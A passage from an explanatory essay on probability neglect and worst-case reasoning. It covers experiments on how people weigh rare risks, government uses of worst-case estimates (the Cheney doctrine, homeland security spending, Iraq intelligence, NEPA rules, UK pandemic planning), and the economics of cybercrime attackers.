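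In a study of risky investments that Sunstein describes, the probability of a loss affected how much people would pay but hardly affected how worried they said they were. Someone who worries as much about a remote danger as about a likely one may therefore still make sensible decisions about both.

### Insurance against terrorism

The availability heuristic can lead people to misjudge a probability, whereas people who neglect probability may believe the correct figure and ignore it. Sunstein admits that in practice it is often hard to tell which is happening.

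A well-known insurance result from Johnson, Hershey and colleagues (1993), in *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions*, has this difficulty. According to Sunstein, people would pay more for flight insurance against losses from "terrorism" than against losses from all causes. The all-causes policy pays out whenever the terrorism policy does, so it can't be worth less.

Sunstein thinks the word "terrorism" makes people picture disaster and stop thinking about probability. But naming terrorism may instead have raised the probability that the buyers had in mind, an effect called unpacking. The purchases were also hypothetical, though Johnson and colleagues give examples from insurance markets that suggest real customers make similar mistakes.

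### How well the findings have held up

The best-known attempt to replicate Rottenstreich and Hsee's work did not reproduce their result. They had also asked 40 people to choose between $50 and a kiss from their favorite movie star. When people were certain to get whichever they chose, 35 percent chose the kiss, but when they had only a 1 percent chance of getting it, 70 percent did. This fitted the theory, because people who care little about the odds of an exciting prize should find it relatively more attractive when the odds are poor. *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018), a large project that repeated 28 psychological experiments, put the same choice to 7,218 people. In that study, 51 percent chose the kiss when it was certain and 47 percent when it was unlikely, a very small difference in the opposite direction.

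The project did not repeat the questions about shocks, and FORRT's entry on *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, in an online atlas of replications, lists no other attempt. So no one has directly retested the shock prices, and writers on risk quote them far more confidently than they should.

Experiments with a different design support the broader idea. In *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014) asked 40 students in Basel what they would pay to avoid each of twelve side effects of a drug. The students then chose between pairs of drugs, and between pairs of gambles that replaced each side effect with a loss of the amount the student had named for it.

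Suppose a student would pay 20 francs to avoid a fever and 25 to avoid insomnia. One drug carries a 15 percent chance of fever and the other a 10 percent chance of insomnia. The expected losses are

20 × 0.15 = 3.00 francs for the first drug and
25 × 0.10 = 2.50 francs for the second.

A student who weighs outcomes by their probabilities picks the second drug. A student who follows the maximin rule, which compares only the worst outcome of each option, picks the first because fever is less bad than insomnia. The students chose the option with the better expected value 61 percent of the time when the losses were sums of money, but only 49 percent when they were side effects. When Pachur and colleagues fitted both rules to the choices, the maximin rule fit more people's choices in the drug problems than in the money problems. In a later study, they recorded which information people looked at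 and found that people paid less attention to probabilities when choosing between drugs.

This is better evidence than the shock prices because it compares each person's choices with their own valuations. The arithmetic problem partly remains, since the students could multiply francs by percentages but not insomnia. The researchers also designed the problems so that the two rules would often lead to different choices, which probably makes the gap larger than in ordinary life.

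Real shocks seem to produce a less extreme result than imaginary ones. *A shocking experiment* describes lotteries in which people faced real painful shocks. Their choices fitted probability weighting, a pattern often found with money, in which people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. People who do this distort probabilities but still use them, so "neglect" is probably too strong a word for what most people do with a frightening risk.

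### Learning a risk from uneventful trials

Drivers, surgeons and software engineers usually get a rough sense of the probability of an accident from how often accidents happen to them, rather than from a written figure. In 2004 Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev compared these two ways of learning. Some people read a description of each gamble, while others saw two unlabeled boxes on a screen and could draw from each as often as they liked, at no cost, before making one choice that counted.

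In one problem, which resembled a decision about insurance, people could accept a sure loss of 3 or take a 10 percent chance of losing 32. The gamble was slightly worse, with an expected loss of 3.2. Of those who read the description, 36 percent took the gamble, compared with 72 percent of those who had learned by drawing.

The main reason is that small samples often miss rare events. If an event happens once in a hundred trials on average, the chance that a person sees none in 20 trials is

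0.99^20 ≈ 0.82.

If an event has a 1 percent chance of happening on each trial, about 82 percent of people who observe 20 trials will never see it, and if they go by their own experience they will treat it as impossible. About 17 percent will see it exactly once and may conclude that it happens one time in twenty, which is five times the true rate. The average rate across the whole group is still one in a hundred, but most people in it have seen a lower rate than that. A person needs 69 trials to have a better than even chance of seeing the event.

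*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. People who learned about the options from experience, by sampling outcomes, chose as if they gave rare events less weight than people who read descriptions did. The difference was about 10 or 13 percentage points, depending on the measure. When people could decide how long to sample, they typically made only 20 draws across both options, and in 36 percent of the problems at least one possible outcome never came up.

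The gap was about 20 points when one option was safe and much smaller when both were risky. When one option was safe, the gap also grew as the rare event became rarer. Many decisions about disasters offer a similar choice, because a precaution has a known cost and going without it is a gamble.

A gap remained even when Wulff and colleagues looked only at cases in which people had seen outcomes at close to their true rates, so missing the rare event is not the only cause. Klingebiel and Zhu (2023), in *Sample decisions with description and experience*, suggest that part of the difference comes from what people learn rather than how they learn it. A reader who sees "10 percent" knows the true probability, while someone who saw one bad outcome in ten draws knows only the results of those draws. Having less confidence in the second figure is reasonable, so not all of the gap is a bias.

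### People who pay nothing and people who pay too much

Gary McClelland, William Schulze and Don Coursey (1993) had people bid for insurance against unlikely losses in a laboratory. Some bid nothing, and others bid far more than the expected loss. Sunstein infers a threshold probability, below which people treat a danger as zero and above which they consider themselves unsafe and pay too much. Hardly anyone bid close to the expected loss, but a researcher who reported only the average bid might have concluded that people value such insurance about right.

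Treating a small probability as zero is often sensible for one person on one occasion, but it becomes a mistake when the risk is repeated many times. In a study that Sunstein cites, 90 percent of people said they would not wear a seat belt after learning that the chance of dying in an accident was 0.00000025 per trip, or one in four million. Over 40,000 trips, a plausible number for a lifetime of driving, the chance rises to about one in a hundred. Governments face the same problem with large populations. A risk of one in 500,000 isn't worth one person's attention, but if 200 million people face it, about 400 of them will be harmed.

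Outside the laboratory, people often seem to buy insurance against losses that would not ruin them but too little against catastrophes (Krantz and Kunreuther, 2007, *Goals and plans in decision making*). Purchases of earthquake insurance jump after an earthquake and then decline as memories fade, although the risk has not necessarily fallen. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, an article for The New Republic, Sunstein suggested using vivid reminders of disasters to get people to protect themselves against dangers they neglect.

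### Worriers and builders

People who warn about a new technology mostly know its worst failures from descriptions, often vivid ones, while the people who build it mostly know it from use, and on most days nothing terrible happens. The experiments suggest that critics will tend to give rare disasters too much weight and builders too little. Dwelling on disaster is therefore not enough reason to dismiss a critic as biased, and a builder may be calm for reasons other than greed or carelessness.

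A gruesome description adds no information when the reader already knows the probability. A clean record is evidence, but weak evidence about rare events. Suppose an engineer has released 20 versions of a product without a serious accident. If the true rate were one accident in ten releases, she would have had only a 12 percent chance of such a run, so she can fairly doubt that the rate is that high. But the run is 82 percent likely if the rate is one in 100 and 98 percent likely if it is one in 1,000, so it barely helps her tell those two rates apart.

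### Are extinction risks underrated?

In a 2008 chapter, *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued that several biases lead people to take human extinction too lightly. Nobody remembers an extinction, so no example comes to mind. People who have lived through small floods tend to treat the worst one they have seen as the worst possible, and many refuse flood insurance even when the government subsidizes it.

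Yudkowsky also relied on scope neglect, the tendency to respond too little to the size of a harm. In one survey he cited, people said they would pay about $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. He thought people respond similarly to human deaths on a vast scale, and that the extinction of the species puts them into a different way of thinking, in which they stop treating the deaths as real.

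The argument about experience is sound but incomplete. A species that can still ask about its own extinction cannot have gone through one, so its clean record would look much the same whether the yearly risk had been small or moderate. But people have also encountered extinction in films and novels, and the research on frightening descriptions suggests that this could lead them to give the risk more weight.

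Scope neglect can make a huge disaster seem less bad than it is, while probability neglect can make its low likelihood count for too little, so the two biases can work against each other. Suppose a hypothetical disaster has a one in 10,000 chance of killing 8 billion people, an expected loss of 800,000 lives. Someone who reacts as if the probability were one in 100 and the death toll 8 million is responding to an expected loss of 80,000, so he takes the danger a tenth as seriously as he should. If he reacted to the same inflated probability but a death toll of 800 million, he would take it ten times too seriously. We can't tell which error is more typical just from knowing that both biases exist.

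None of the experiments on shocks, side effects or boxes asked about human extinction, and we can't check answers about extinction in the same way. A researcher can show that $7 is too much for a 1 percent chance of a shock because she set the chance herself. Nobody knows the probability of extinction, and people's estimates of very small probabilities depend heavily on how the question is asked. Yudkowsky's chapter gives good reasons to expect that many people neglect the subject, but it does not establish that they underestimate the probability of extinction.

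Yudkowsky warned that anyone who knows enough biases can find one to fit any argument they dislike. People can dismiss fear of extinction as probability neglect, or indifference to it as a failure of imagination. Either diagnosis may be right, but whoever makes it still needs an independent reason to think the risk is low or high.

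## How worst-case estimates were used in government

Officials often have to prepare for disasters that have few or no precedents, and many start from a deliberately pessimistic assumption. This may be sensible in a planning office or an intelligence committee, but the assumption then passes to ministers, journalists and the public, who may take it for a forecast or act as if it were one. British and American governments have treated worst-case assumptions this way several times in the past fifty years, though at least one official worst case was far too mild.

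### The one percent doctrine

In November 2001 US Vice President Dick Cheney discussed with the head of the CIA and the national security adviser whether al Qaeda might want a nuclear weapon. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, whose account Evans recounts in *Nightmare Scenario* (2012), Cheney said that if there was a 1 percent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al Qaeda build a bomb, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response".

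Cheney added that he was talking about the response, not the analysis, so he wasn't claiming that the scientists were probably helping. His rule is worst-case thinking in Schneier's sense, but it doesn't involve a mistaken belief. The account is secondhand, and we can't tell from one remark at a meeting which later decisions followed from it.

Whether the rule gives bad advice depends on the response. Let p be the probability of a disaster if nobody takes a precaution, L the loss it would cause, C the cost of the precaution and r the share of the risk that the precaution removes. Without the precaution, the expected loss is pL. With it, people pay C and still face an expected loss of p(1 − r)L. The precaution is worth its cost when

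C + p(1 − r)L < pL,

which simplifies to

p > C / (rL).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, which is very low for a cheap precaution against a huge loss and may be high for an expensive precaution.

Two critics of American counterterrorism spending, Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, put the loss from a nuclear bomb at New York's Grand Central Terminal at up to $5 trillion. Suppose that investigating the scientists costs $10 million and removes a tenth of the risk of such an attack, while a war costs $1 trillion and removes half of it. (Only the $5 trillion is a published figure.) The break-even probabilities are

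$10 million / (0.1 × $5 trillion) = 0.00002 for the investigation and
$1 trillion / (0.5 × $5 trillion) = 0.4 for the war.

If there is a 1 percent chance that the scientists are helping, and one in a hundred such collaborations would end in an attack, the probability of an attack is 0.0001. That is five times the probability needed to justify the investigation, but a tiny fraction of the probability needed to justify the war. Someone who treats the attack as certain would approve both.

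### Testing a trillion dollars of security spending

After the attacks of September 2001, American intelligence estimated that as many as 5,000 al Qaeda operatives were in the United States. Rudy Giuliani, then mayor of New York, later recalled that any security expert would have predicted dozens of similar attacks over several years. By 2005 the FBI and other agencies had not found a true al Qaeda sleeper cell in the country. Mueller and Stewart estimate that the extra cost of domestic security over the decade after the attacks was more than $1 trillion, including indirect costs such as airport delays.

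John Mueller, a political scientist, and Mark Stewart, an engineer, complained that the Department of Homeland Security studied how bad an attack would be but hardly ever how likely it was. They described a system in which officials scored possible targets by adding up to 80 points for vulnerability and the consequences of an attack to up to 20 points for its likelihood. Under such a system, a stadium that nobody would ever attack, with 75 points for vulnerability and consequences and none for likelihood, would outrank a warehouse with 40 and 20. Multiplying probability by loss would rank the warehouse above the stadium.

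The department also declined to do a full cost-benefit study of scanning every shipping container bound for the United States. It agreed that the study would be useful but said it would burden the agency's resources. In 2010, after reviewing the department's methods for nearly two years, a National Research Council committee advised placing only low confidence in most of the department's risk analyses, except those on natural disasters.

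Mueller and Stewart therefore did the sum themselves. They counted $75 billion a year of additional government spending, and left out private spending and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. They assumed that older security measures and a more watchful public had already removed half the risk, and that the new spending removed another 45 percentage points. They considered this generous. For attacks that each cost $100 million, the formula gives

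$75 billion / (0.45 × $100 million) ≈ 1,667.

A probability can't exceed 1, so this figure is a rate, the number of such attacks that would have to succeed each year without the new spending.

| Loss from one attack | Comparable event | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Car bomb that failed in Times Square, 2010 | 1,667 a year |
| $1 billion | | 167 a year |
| $5 billion | London bombings, 2005 | 33 a year |
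| $200 billion | September 11, 2001 | About 1 a year |
| $5 trillion | Nuclear bomb at Grand Central | 1 in 30 years |

The assumption about effectiveness makes little difference. Even if the new spending had removed all the remaining risk, it would have needed to stop 1,500 attacks of the smallest kind each year.

Attacks may have been rare because the spending worked. The formula allows for this, since it depends on how many attacks would have succeeded without the money, but nobody can observe that number. Mueller and Stewart answered that even if every plot exposed since 2001 had succeeded, the damage would have fallen far short of what the spending needed to prevent. Their answer leaves out plots that people never began because they expected to fail. Still, attacks were also rare before 2001, when the government spent much less, so it is hard to believe that deterrence was preventing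 more than four car bombs a day.

Indirect losses also matter, because an attack can do most of its damage through people's reactions. If a bombing provokes a war that costs $5 trillion, the spending pays for itself by preventing one such bombing every 30 years. Mueller and Stewart accepted this, but replied that the sensible precaution would then be to restrain the reaction.

Attacks may also come in clusters. Ten $1 billion bombings over ten years might do $10 billion of damage, but ten in one week might keep people away from trains and shops for months and do $100 billion. We should then count that week as a single $100 billion event. The spending would have to prevent about 1.7 such weeks a year, which is still implausible.

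The table has another limitation, which is that each row treats one size of attack as the only threat. Suppose that without the new spending the country would suffer ten $100 million attacks and one attack like London's every year, another September 11 every ten years, and a nuclear bomb every 300 years. (These rates are invented.) The expected loss per year, in billions of dollars, would be

1 + 5 + 20 + 16.7 = 42.7.

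The spending would cost $75 billion and remove 45 percent of this, about $19 billion. With the other rates unchanged, it would break even only if the nuclear bomb went off about once every 36 years. So the case for the spending depends almost entirely on the rarest attack, which people know least about. Mueller and Stewart said that anyone who thinks nuclear terrorism is dangerously likely should spend the money on preventing it. Their argument is reasonable, because a concrete barrier outside an office building would not stop a nuclear bomb.

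Their argument from insurance was less convincing. In 2009 the median premium for terrorism cover on a $303 million property was $9,541 a year, from which they inferred that insurers put the chance of an attack on it below one in 30,000. But insurers had resumed selling this cover only after the federal government agreed to share the risk of large losses, so the premium may leave out much of the cost of the worst attacks.

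### Iraq's weapons

Before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, the British government relied on the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which assesses secret intelligence for ministers. An official inquiry led by Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, reviewed the committee's work in 2004. United Nations inspectors had worked effectively in Iraq during the 1990s but could not account for all the weapons Iraq was thought to have had. Analysts had to decide how to interpret this gap, and their worst case was an assumption rather than a numerical estimate.

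The JIC steadily lowered its estimates of Iraq's capabilities until about 1995, Butler said in *The Review of Intelligence*, his statement at the launch of the Butler Review's report. Suspicion grew after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected and Iraq admitted to programs it had hidden. According to *Iraq WMD assessments, pre-July 2002*, part of the later Iraq Inquiry's report, the Butler Review found signs that this led to the committee "making its estimates of Iraqi capabilities on an over-cautious or worst case basis", and that this was "not always declared as such".

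This finding is about assessments from 1995 to 1998, several years before the government made its public case for war. It applies much more to chemical and biological weapons than to nuclear ones. The Butler Review praised the nuclear assessments because they considered alternative hypotheses and identified errors in earlier assessments. In the chemical and biological assessments, the committee gave less thought to alternatives and applied a different "burden of proof" to Iraq's declarations.

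The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because chemical and biological programs can use materials that also have civilian uses, which makes them easier to hide than nuclear ones. But the same committee was judging the same dictator in the same years, and its nuclear work suggests that analysts can be suspicious without producing worst-case estimates if they keep asking what else could explain the evidence. The psychological experiments in which people explained a second outcome also support this.

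In September 2002, the government published a dossier, based mainly on the committee's assessments, to support "stronger action" against Iraq, according to the Arms Control Association. Disarmament Diplomacy quotes Butler's conclusion that the dossier did not convey the committee's warnings about the limits of its intelligence clearly enough. The Butler Review also warned that worst-case estimates, as people repeat them, can lose their caveats and become the accepted view.

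Inspectors found no stockpiles of banned weapons in Iraq after the 2003 invasion. This does not show that worst-case estimates caused the war, since the Butler Review also criticized the use of doubtful human sources, and ministers had reasons for fighting that did not come from the Joint Intelligence Committee. But ministers cannot correct for a worst-case estimate if they don't know it is one.

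### An American rule that required a worst case

American environmental law once required federal agencies to describe the worst case publicly when they lacked information about a possible harm. The National Environmental Policy Act requires agencies to publish an environmental impact statement before any major action that could significantly affect the environment. The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office that advises on the law, added the worst-case requirement in a 1978 rule.

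Masterman, who opposed the rule, set out its steps in *Worst Case Analysis* (1989). An agency first had to disclose what it didn't know. If the missing information was essential and the cost of getting it was not exorbitant, the agency had to get it. Otherwise it had to weigh the need for the project against the possible harm. If it decided to go ahead, it had to describe the worst case and state how likely it was.

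Because the rule required agencies to indicate how likely the worst case was, it did not call for possibilistic reasoning. In the council's example, an agency planning a cooling-water facility did not know how many young fish the intake would trap. The agency had to consider that the area might lose its commercial or sport fishery and indicate how likely that was.

Worst-case analysis caused trouble when nobody could estimate the probability of the worst case. The Bureau of Land Management wanted to spray herbicides on forests in Oregon and argued that it did not have to analyze an improbable worst case. In 1983 a federal appeals court ruled that the bureau had to describe the worst case and consider its probability separately. The next year the court ruled that, because nobody had established a safe dose, agencies had to assume in their worst-case analyses that the herbicides caused cancer,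 whether or not credible data supported this. Only then could they consider how likely it was.

This procedure formally separates imagining a harm from estimating its probability, as Schneier wants. But an agency without data could describe the cancers in detail and say almost nothing useful about their likelihood, so readers would get a vivid picture of the harm with no figure for its probability.

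In 1983 the U.S. Council on Environmental Quality proposed to exempt extremely unlikely effects from its worst-case analysis requirement. It withdrew the proposal after commenters objected that agencies could then ignore harms that were improbable but severe. In 1986 the council replaced the requirement with a rule that agencies summarize the credible scientific evidence and evaluate the possible harm by generally accepted methods. The new rule still covered reasonably foreseeable harms, including disasters, even if their probability was low.

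Evans suggests that the government changed its mind because worst-case discussions provoke overreactions. But Masterman lists six complaints that the council had received, and none is about frightening the public. The complaints include that an agency can always imagine something worse, that experts in risk analysis did not support the method, and that the work took resources from more useful studies.

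In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a case about a proposed ski resort in a national forest, the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that the National Environmental Policy Act itself does not require a worst-case analysis. Earlier court decisions had required agencies to describe environmental effects despite uncertainty, but had not prescribed this method. The justices acknowledged that the Council on Environmental Quality's old rule, which did require worst-case analysis, was in some ways more demanding than its replacement. They deferred to the council because it had good reason to change a heavily criticized rule, and because the new one was meant to keep highly speculative harms from distorting decisions. They did not rely on any test of whether readers of worst-case analyses made worse decisions.

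While the Court was preparing its opinion, the tanker Exxon Valdez struck a reef in Alaska and spilled more than ten million gallons of oil. The law-review article *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council and the New "Worst Case Analysis" Regulation* notes that the spill overwhelmed efforts to contain it. The spill showed that a worst case can happen, but a large spill from a loaded tanker is hardly speculative, so an agency working under the 1986 rule would probably have had to consider one too.

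Neither version of the rule is still in force. President Trump revoked the order behind the Council on Environmental Quality's regulations in January 2025. The council then removed all of them, which it confirmed in *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026). It did so because it might no longer have the authority to bind other agencies, a reason unrelated to the merits of worst-case analysis. The act remains law, and the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker* notes that agencies were still bound by their own regulations. Many agencies published new procedures in the summer of 2025.

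### 65,000 deaths from swine flu

British planners use the term "reasonable worst case" for a scenario that is severe but still plausible enough to prepare for. For years their scenario for pandemic influenza involved 750,000 deaths. A planning document that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published as evidence explains how they arrived at it. Up to half the population might fall ill, and up to 2.5 percent of those might die. For a population of about 60 million, this gives

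60,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.025 = 750,000.

The same document warns that combining the figures "can be misleading", since a pandemic is relatively unlikely to be at the high end for both illness and deaths. If each had a one in ten chance of being that bad, and the two were unrelated, the chance of both would be one in a hundred. Guidance for local planners, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) also published, said there was no known association between how easily an influenza virus spreads and how severe it is. It concluded that a virus could be bad in both respects, and that pandemics much worse than the reasonable worst case were possible. Both conclusions are true, but without an association, a virus is less likely to be bad in both respects than in either one alone.

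According to Nichols and Zeckhauser in *The Perils of Prudence*, most health regulators given two estimates of a cancer risk, one ten times the other, would use the higher one even if it was much less likely to be accurate. If an agency does this at several steps of a calculation, the final result can be far more extreme than anyone intended at any one step.

When a new influenza virus, known as swine flu, reached Britain in 2009, scientists advising the government produced figures to help hospitals and emergency services plan. In July the government released a reasonable worst case of 65,000 deaths. According to *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (Hine, 2010), an independent review that the government had commissioned, England's chief medical officer carefully explained to journalists that the figures were for planning and were not predictions. Hine wrote that some journalists reported this responsibly,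 but the impression spread that the government was predicting 65,000 deaths. By March 2010 the pandemic had killed 457 people in the United Kingdom.

People Hine interviewed agreed that the term was unhelpful, because "reasonable" implies that the scenario is fairly likely. She recommended that health departments reconsider it. After the first wave of infections, the scientists could forecast the second very accurately, but the government never used these forecasts in public because it was still concentrating on planning assumptions.

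Williams (2010) reported that the response cost £1.2 billion, of which about £655 million went on drugs, equipment and vaccine deals in anticipation of a flu epidemic. The figure of 65,000 probably did not prompt the drug and vaccine purchases, because the government had announced a larger stockpile of antiviral drugs in April 2009 and agreements for up to 90 million doses of vaccine in May, two months before it released the figure. The planners had largely been preparing for bird flu, a much deadlier virus.

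Nor does the low death toll show that the spending was a mistake. Suppose the government valued preventing a death at £1 million, and its £1.2 billion would have halved the deaths in the worst case. (Both assumptions are invented.) The loss in the worst case would be £65 billion, and the break-even probability would be

£1.2 billion / (0.5 × £65 billion) ≈ 0.037.

If the worst case had a 4 percent chance of happening in the spring of 2009, the spending was reasonable, even though there was a 96 percent chance that the pandemic would be mild. Hine judged the response "proportionate and effective" but criticized officials' tendency to assume the worst in an emergency and spend accordingly. They could instead plan for the most likely outcome, watch events closely and change course if necessary. She wanted ministers to choose deliberately between the two approaches.

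### Planning for the wrong pandemic

British planners continued to focus on influenza after 2010. They told local services to prepare for 210,000 to 315,000 additional deaths, perhaps half of them within three weeks, and to expect national help if a pandemic was worse than that. The UK government's *Exercise Cygnus Report* describes a rehearsal in which officials faced the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that could cause 200,000 to 400,000 deaths. In that scenario, the government had already ordered a vaccine.

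The planners had a separate, much milder scenario for new infectious diseases other than influenza. The 2017 public risk register suggested that such a disease might make several thousand people ill and kill up to 100. Covid-19 later killed more than 200,000 people in Britain.

In July 2024 the Covid-19 Inquiry's first report (Module 1) concluded that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. It criticized planners for relying on a single scenario and for concentrating on how to cope with an epidemic's effects instead of how to stop it spreading. The figure of 750,000 deaths may have encouraged this focus on coping, because it left out the effect of any countermeasures and so was more useful for planning mortuary space than for planning testing and quarantine.

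The inquiry recommended assessing a wider range of scenarios. In its January 2025 response, the government broadly accepted this part of the criticism, and it held a national pandemic exercise called Pegasus that autumn. More scenarios should make planners less likely to miss the next disease, but the government will still have to decide how much to spend on each. Hine had already pointed out that ministers would have to decide whether to pay for the capacity to cope with all 750,000 deaths.

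This failure complicates the case against worst-case thinking. British officials had imagined a terrible pandemic for years, but they gave too little thought to kinds other than influenza. Some of their influenza preparations were still useful against Covid-19, which supports Schneier's preference for measures that help whatever the threat turns out to be.

### Failures of imagination

The economist Thomas Schelling described this kind of mistake in 1962, in his foreword to Roberta Wohlstetter's history of the attack on Pearl Harbor. He warned that planners tend to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". A contingency they haven't considered looks strange, so they think it unlikely and see no reason to consider it. He also thought planners become preoccupied with a few dangers that are familiar rather than likely. Two decades later, the experiment in which students thought they were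 less likely to catch a disease with hard-to-imagine symptoms supported his view.

The 9/11 Commission reached a similar conclusion in 2004. It found failures of imagination, policy, capability and management, and called the failure of imagination the most important. It wanted government agencies to routinely imagine possible attacks. The Department of Homeland Security's day with science-fiction writers was one attempt to supply that imagination.

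Schneier rejected this diagnosis. He blamed poor central coordination and poor local control within the FBI, along with some luck on the attackers' part. The commission's own account partly supports him, because it describes officials who, well before 2001, had thought of terrorists using an aircraft as a weapon. The agencies responsible had not worked out how to detect or defend against such an attack. Such agencies need analysts to follow up existing scenarios more than they need new ones.

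Imagination is still useful under Schneier's explanation, because officials can't investigate a danger that nobody has raised. Schelling's planners would have dismissed a strange scenario before anyone had studied it. The commission and Schneier also knew which plot had succeeded, but in 2000 it was one of many that officials could have worried about, and following up every one would have cost a great deal.

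Hindsight affects all of these cases. People study the intelligence on Iraq because inspectors found no stockpiles, and the pandemic plans because one pandemic was mild and another was devastating. Few people write about a worst-case figure when the disaster never comes and nobody spends much preparing for it. So the cases can show how a planning assumption turns into a supposed forecast, or how planners overlook a disease, but not how often either happens or whether official worst cases are usually too high or too low.

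To check how often worst-case figures are exceeded, researchers would have to collect them before anyone knew the outcomes. Suppose a government publishes 50 such figures, each with a 1 percent chance of being too low over the next few years. If the risks are independent, the chance that all 50 hold is 0.99^50, or about 61 percent. Even a careful government would therefore have about a 39 percent chance of seeing at least one figure exceeded, and critics would probably write about that one. Britain's risk register now gives a likelihood band for each scenario, so researchers could eventually check its figures this way.

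## What attackers could do and what they do

Unlike a virus, a human attacker looks for weaknesses, as a burglar looks for an unlocked window. That search can turn a very rare failure into a likely one, which is why security professionals distrust small probabilities. But attackers have limited time and money, and they never try most of the attacks that would work. To judge whether someone will attack, and not only whether someone could, we also need to know what an attacker would gain and how much time and money the attack would take.

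### Failures that someone is looking for

If 1 in every 10,000 possible inputs makes a system fail, a random input causes a failure with probability 0.0001. An attacker searches for inputs that cause failure, so the probability of failure under attack is the probability that the search finds one. That probability may be close to 1 even when such inputs are very rare.

A four-digit PIN has the same odds, since one code in 10,000 opens the account, but the chance of getting in depends on how many codes a person tries and which ones. Someone who types four digits by accident will almost never get in, while a thief who can try every code certainly will. If the cash machine keeps the card after three wrong guesses, the thief's chance falls to 3 in 10,000, or somewhat more if he starts with popular codes such as 1234.

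The chance that an attack does harm therefore has two parts:

P(harm) = P(someone attacks) × P(the attack succeeds).

This reasoning needs someone or something to do the searching, and people disagree about whether the training of an AI system qualifies.

Cryptographers usually set the first part to 1 and assume a very capable attacker. Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao, for example, wanted a protocol for secret messages to be safe whatever a saboteur did. Cryptographers can't know who will want to read a message in thirty years, and once one person has broken a code, others can easily copy the method. Strengthening a key also takes little extra computation, because each added binary digit doubles the number of possible keys. A key of 128 binary digits has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, and a machine that tested a trillion of them every second would need about 10^19 years to try them all. A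 worst-case standard is therefore practical for keys, though it would be ruinously expensive in a building code.

Making a whole computer system meet such a standard is much harder. Böhme (2024), in *Guarantees in Security*, argued that we have to assume any sufficiently large piece of software contains exploitable flaws. One of his examples is seL4, a small operating-system core with 8,700 lines of code. Its developers wrote 200,000 lines of proof, part of which showed that seL4 would keep data confidential. That part did not cover timing, and four years after the confidentiality proof, researchers revealed Spectre, an attack that works out secrets from tiny differences in how long a processor takes to do things.

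Böhme also described a hacking contest in which one man, Manfred Paul, broke into Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Edge. Chrome alone has about 3.5 billion users. Böhme concluded that most people on Earth had been using browsers that attackers could break into. He was probably right, but most of those people came to no harm.

### Attackers need to make a profit

Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley, two researchers at Microsoft, tried to explain this gap between possible and actual harm in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). They pointed out that most internet criminals attack large numbers of people and have to make a profit overall. The criminals' takings therefore depend on the precautions of everyone they attack, which Florêncio and Herley called a sum-of-effort defense. The common saying that security is only as strong as its weakest link fits an attacker who is set on one victim and will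 keep trying until something works.

Their example is a bank customer whose password is the name of her dog. Anyone who learns the name can empty her account, so she looks like an easy victim. Suppose, using invented figures, that it costs a criminal $1 to learn the name of one person's dog, and that one name in 1,000 opens an account from which he can take $200. Researching a million people would cost him $1 million and bring in $200,000. If half the customers who use their dog's name switch to a better password, he would take only $100,000, and the attack becomes less attractive even against those who changed nothing.

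Herley developed the argument further in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*. He began with a textbook threat model in which an attacker, Mallory, keeps trying every available attack on a defender, Alice, so Alice has to block them all. But the internet had about two billion users when Herley wrote. Even if there were two million cybercriminals, users would outnumber them a thousand to one, so few users could have an attacker devoted to them. Most users ignore most security precautions and still escape regular harm, which would be hard to explain if every precaution were necessary.

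Herley's condition for a criminal who wants money is

E(G) > C,

where E(G) is the average gain from an attack and C is its average cost. The average gain includes the attacks that fail. The cost includes finding victims and turning access into money, which Herley thought was much harder than it looks. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so a thief with a stolen password needs a "money mule", someone who accepts the transfer and sends the money on by a method that can't be undone. A mule is good for only one or two transfers. Hijacked computers sold for 10 to 18 cents each, and one network of them that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners $2.7 million.

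Hackers took over several of the journalist Mat Honan's accounts and wiped his devices. He thought he was lucky, because they could have used his email to get into his bank account. Herley thought Honan was almost certainly wrong, because the hackers would have struggled to get any money out. Honan treated the theft he imagined as a narrow escape without asking how the hackers would have managed it.

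Criminals who earn little can still do a lot of harm. In a 2017 IEEE interview, *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness*, Herley said that spammers earned less than $100 million a year worldwide but did far more damage by wasting everyone's time. He also doubted that the much larger survey estimates for cybercrime as a whole were even within a factor of 100 of the truth.

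### Picking victims

Some attacks, such as mass phishing emails, cost hardly more to send to a million people than to a thousand. Herley thought everyone needs protection against these. Most kinds of attack take some work on each victim, so they are profitable only if the criminal chooses victims well.

Let d be the share of people who are worthwhile victims, meaning that the attack would succeed and bring in more than it cost. Let T be the share of his attacks that must succeed for the criminal to make a profit. He can't see directly who is worthwhile, so he relies on some sign, such as a person's job or address. Suppose that a fraction *a* of worthwhile victims show the sign, and a fraction *b* of everyone else. If he attacks everyone who shows it, his success rate is

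da / (da + (1 − d)b).

When d and T are small, this rate reaches T only if the sign is at least about T/d times as common among worthwhile victims as among other people.

In Herley's example, one person in 10,000 is a worthwhile victim and one attack in 20 has to succeed. This gives

T/d = 0.05 / 0.0001 = 500.

A city of a million people would have 100 worthwhile victims. If 80 of them show the sign, the criminal can afford 1,600 attacks, so at most 1,520 of the other 999,900 people can show it too. (Without the approximation, the required ratio is 526.)

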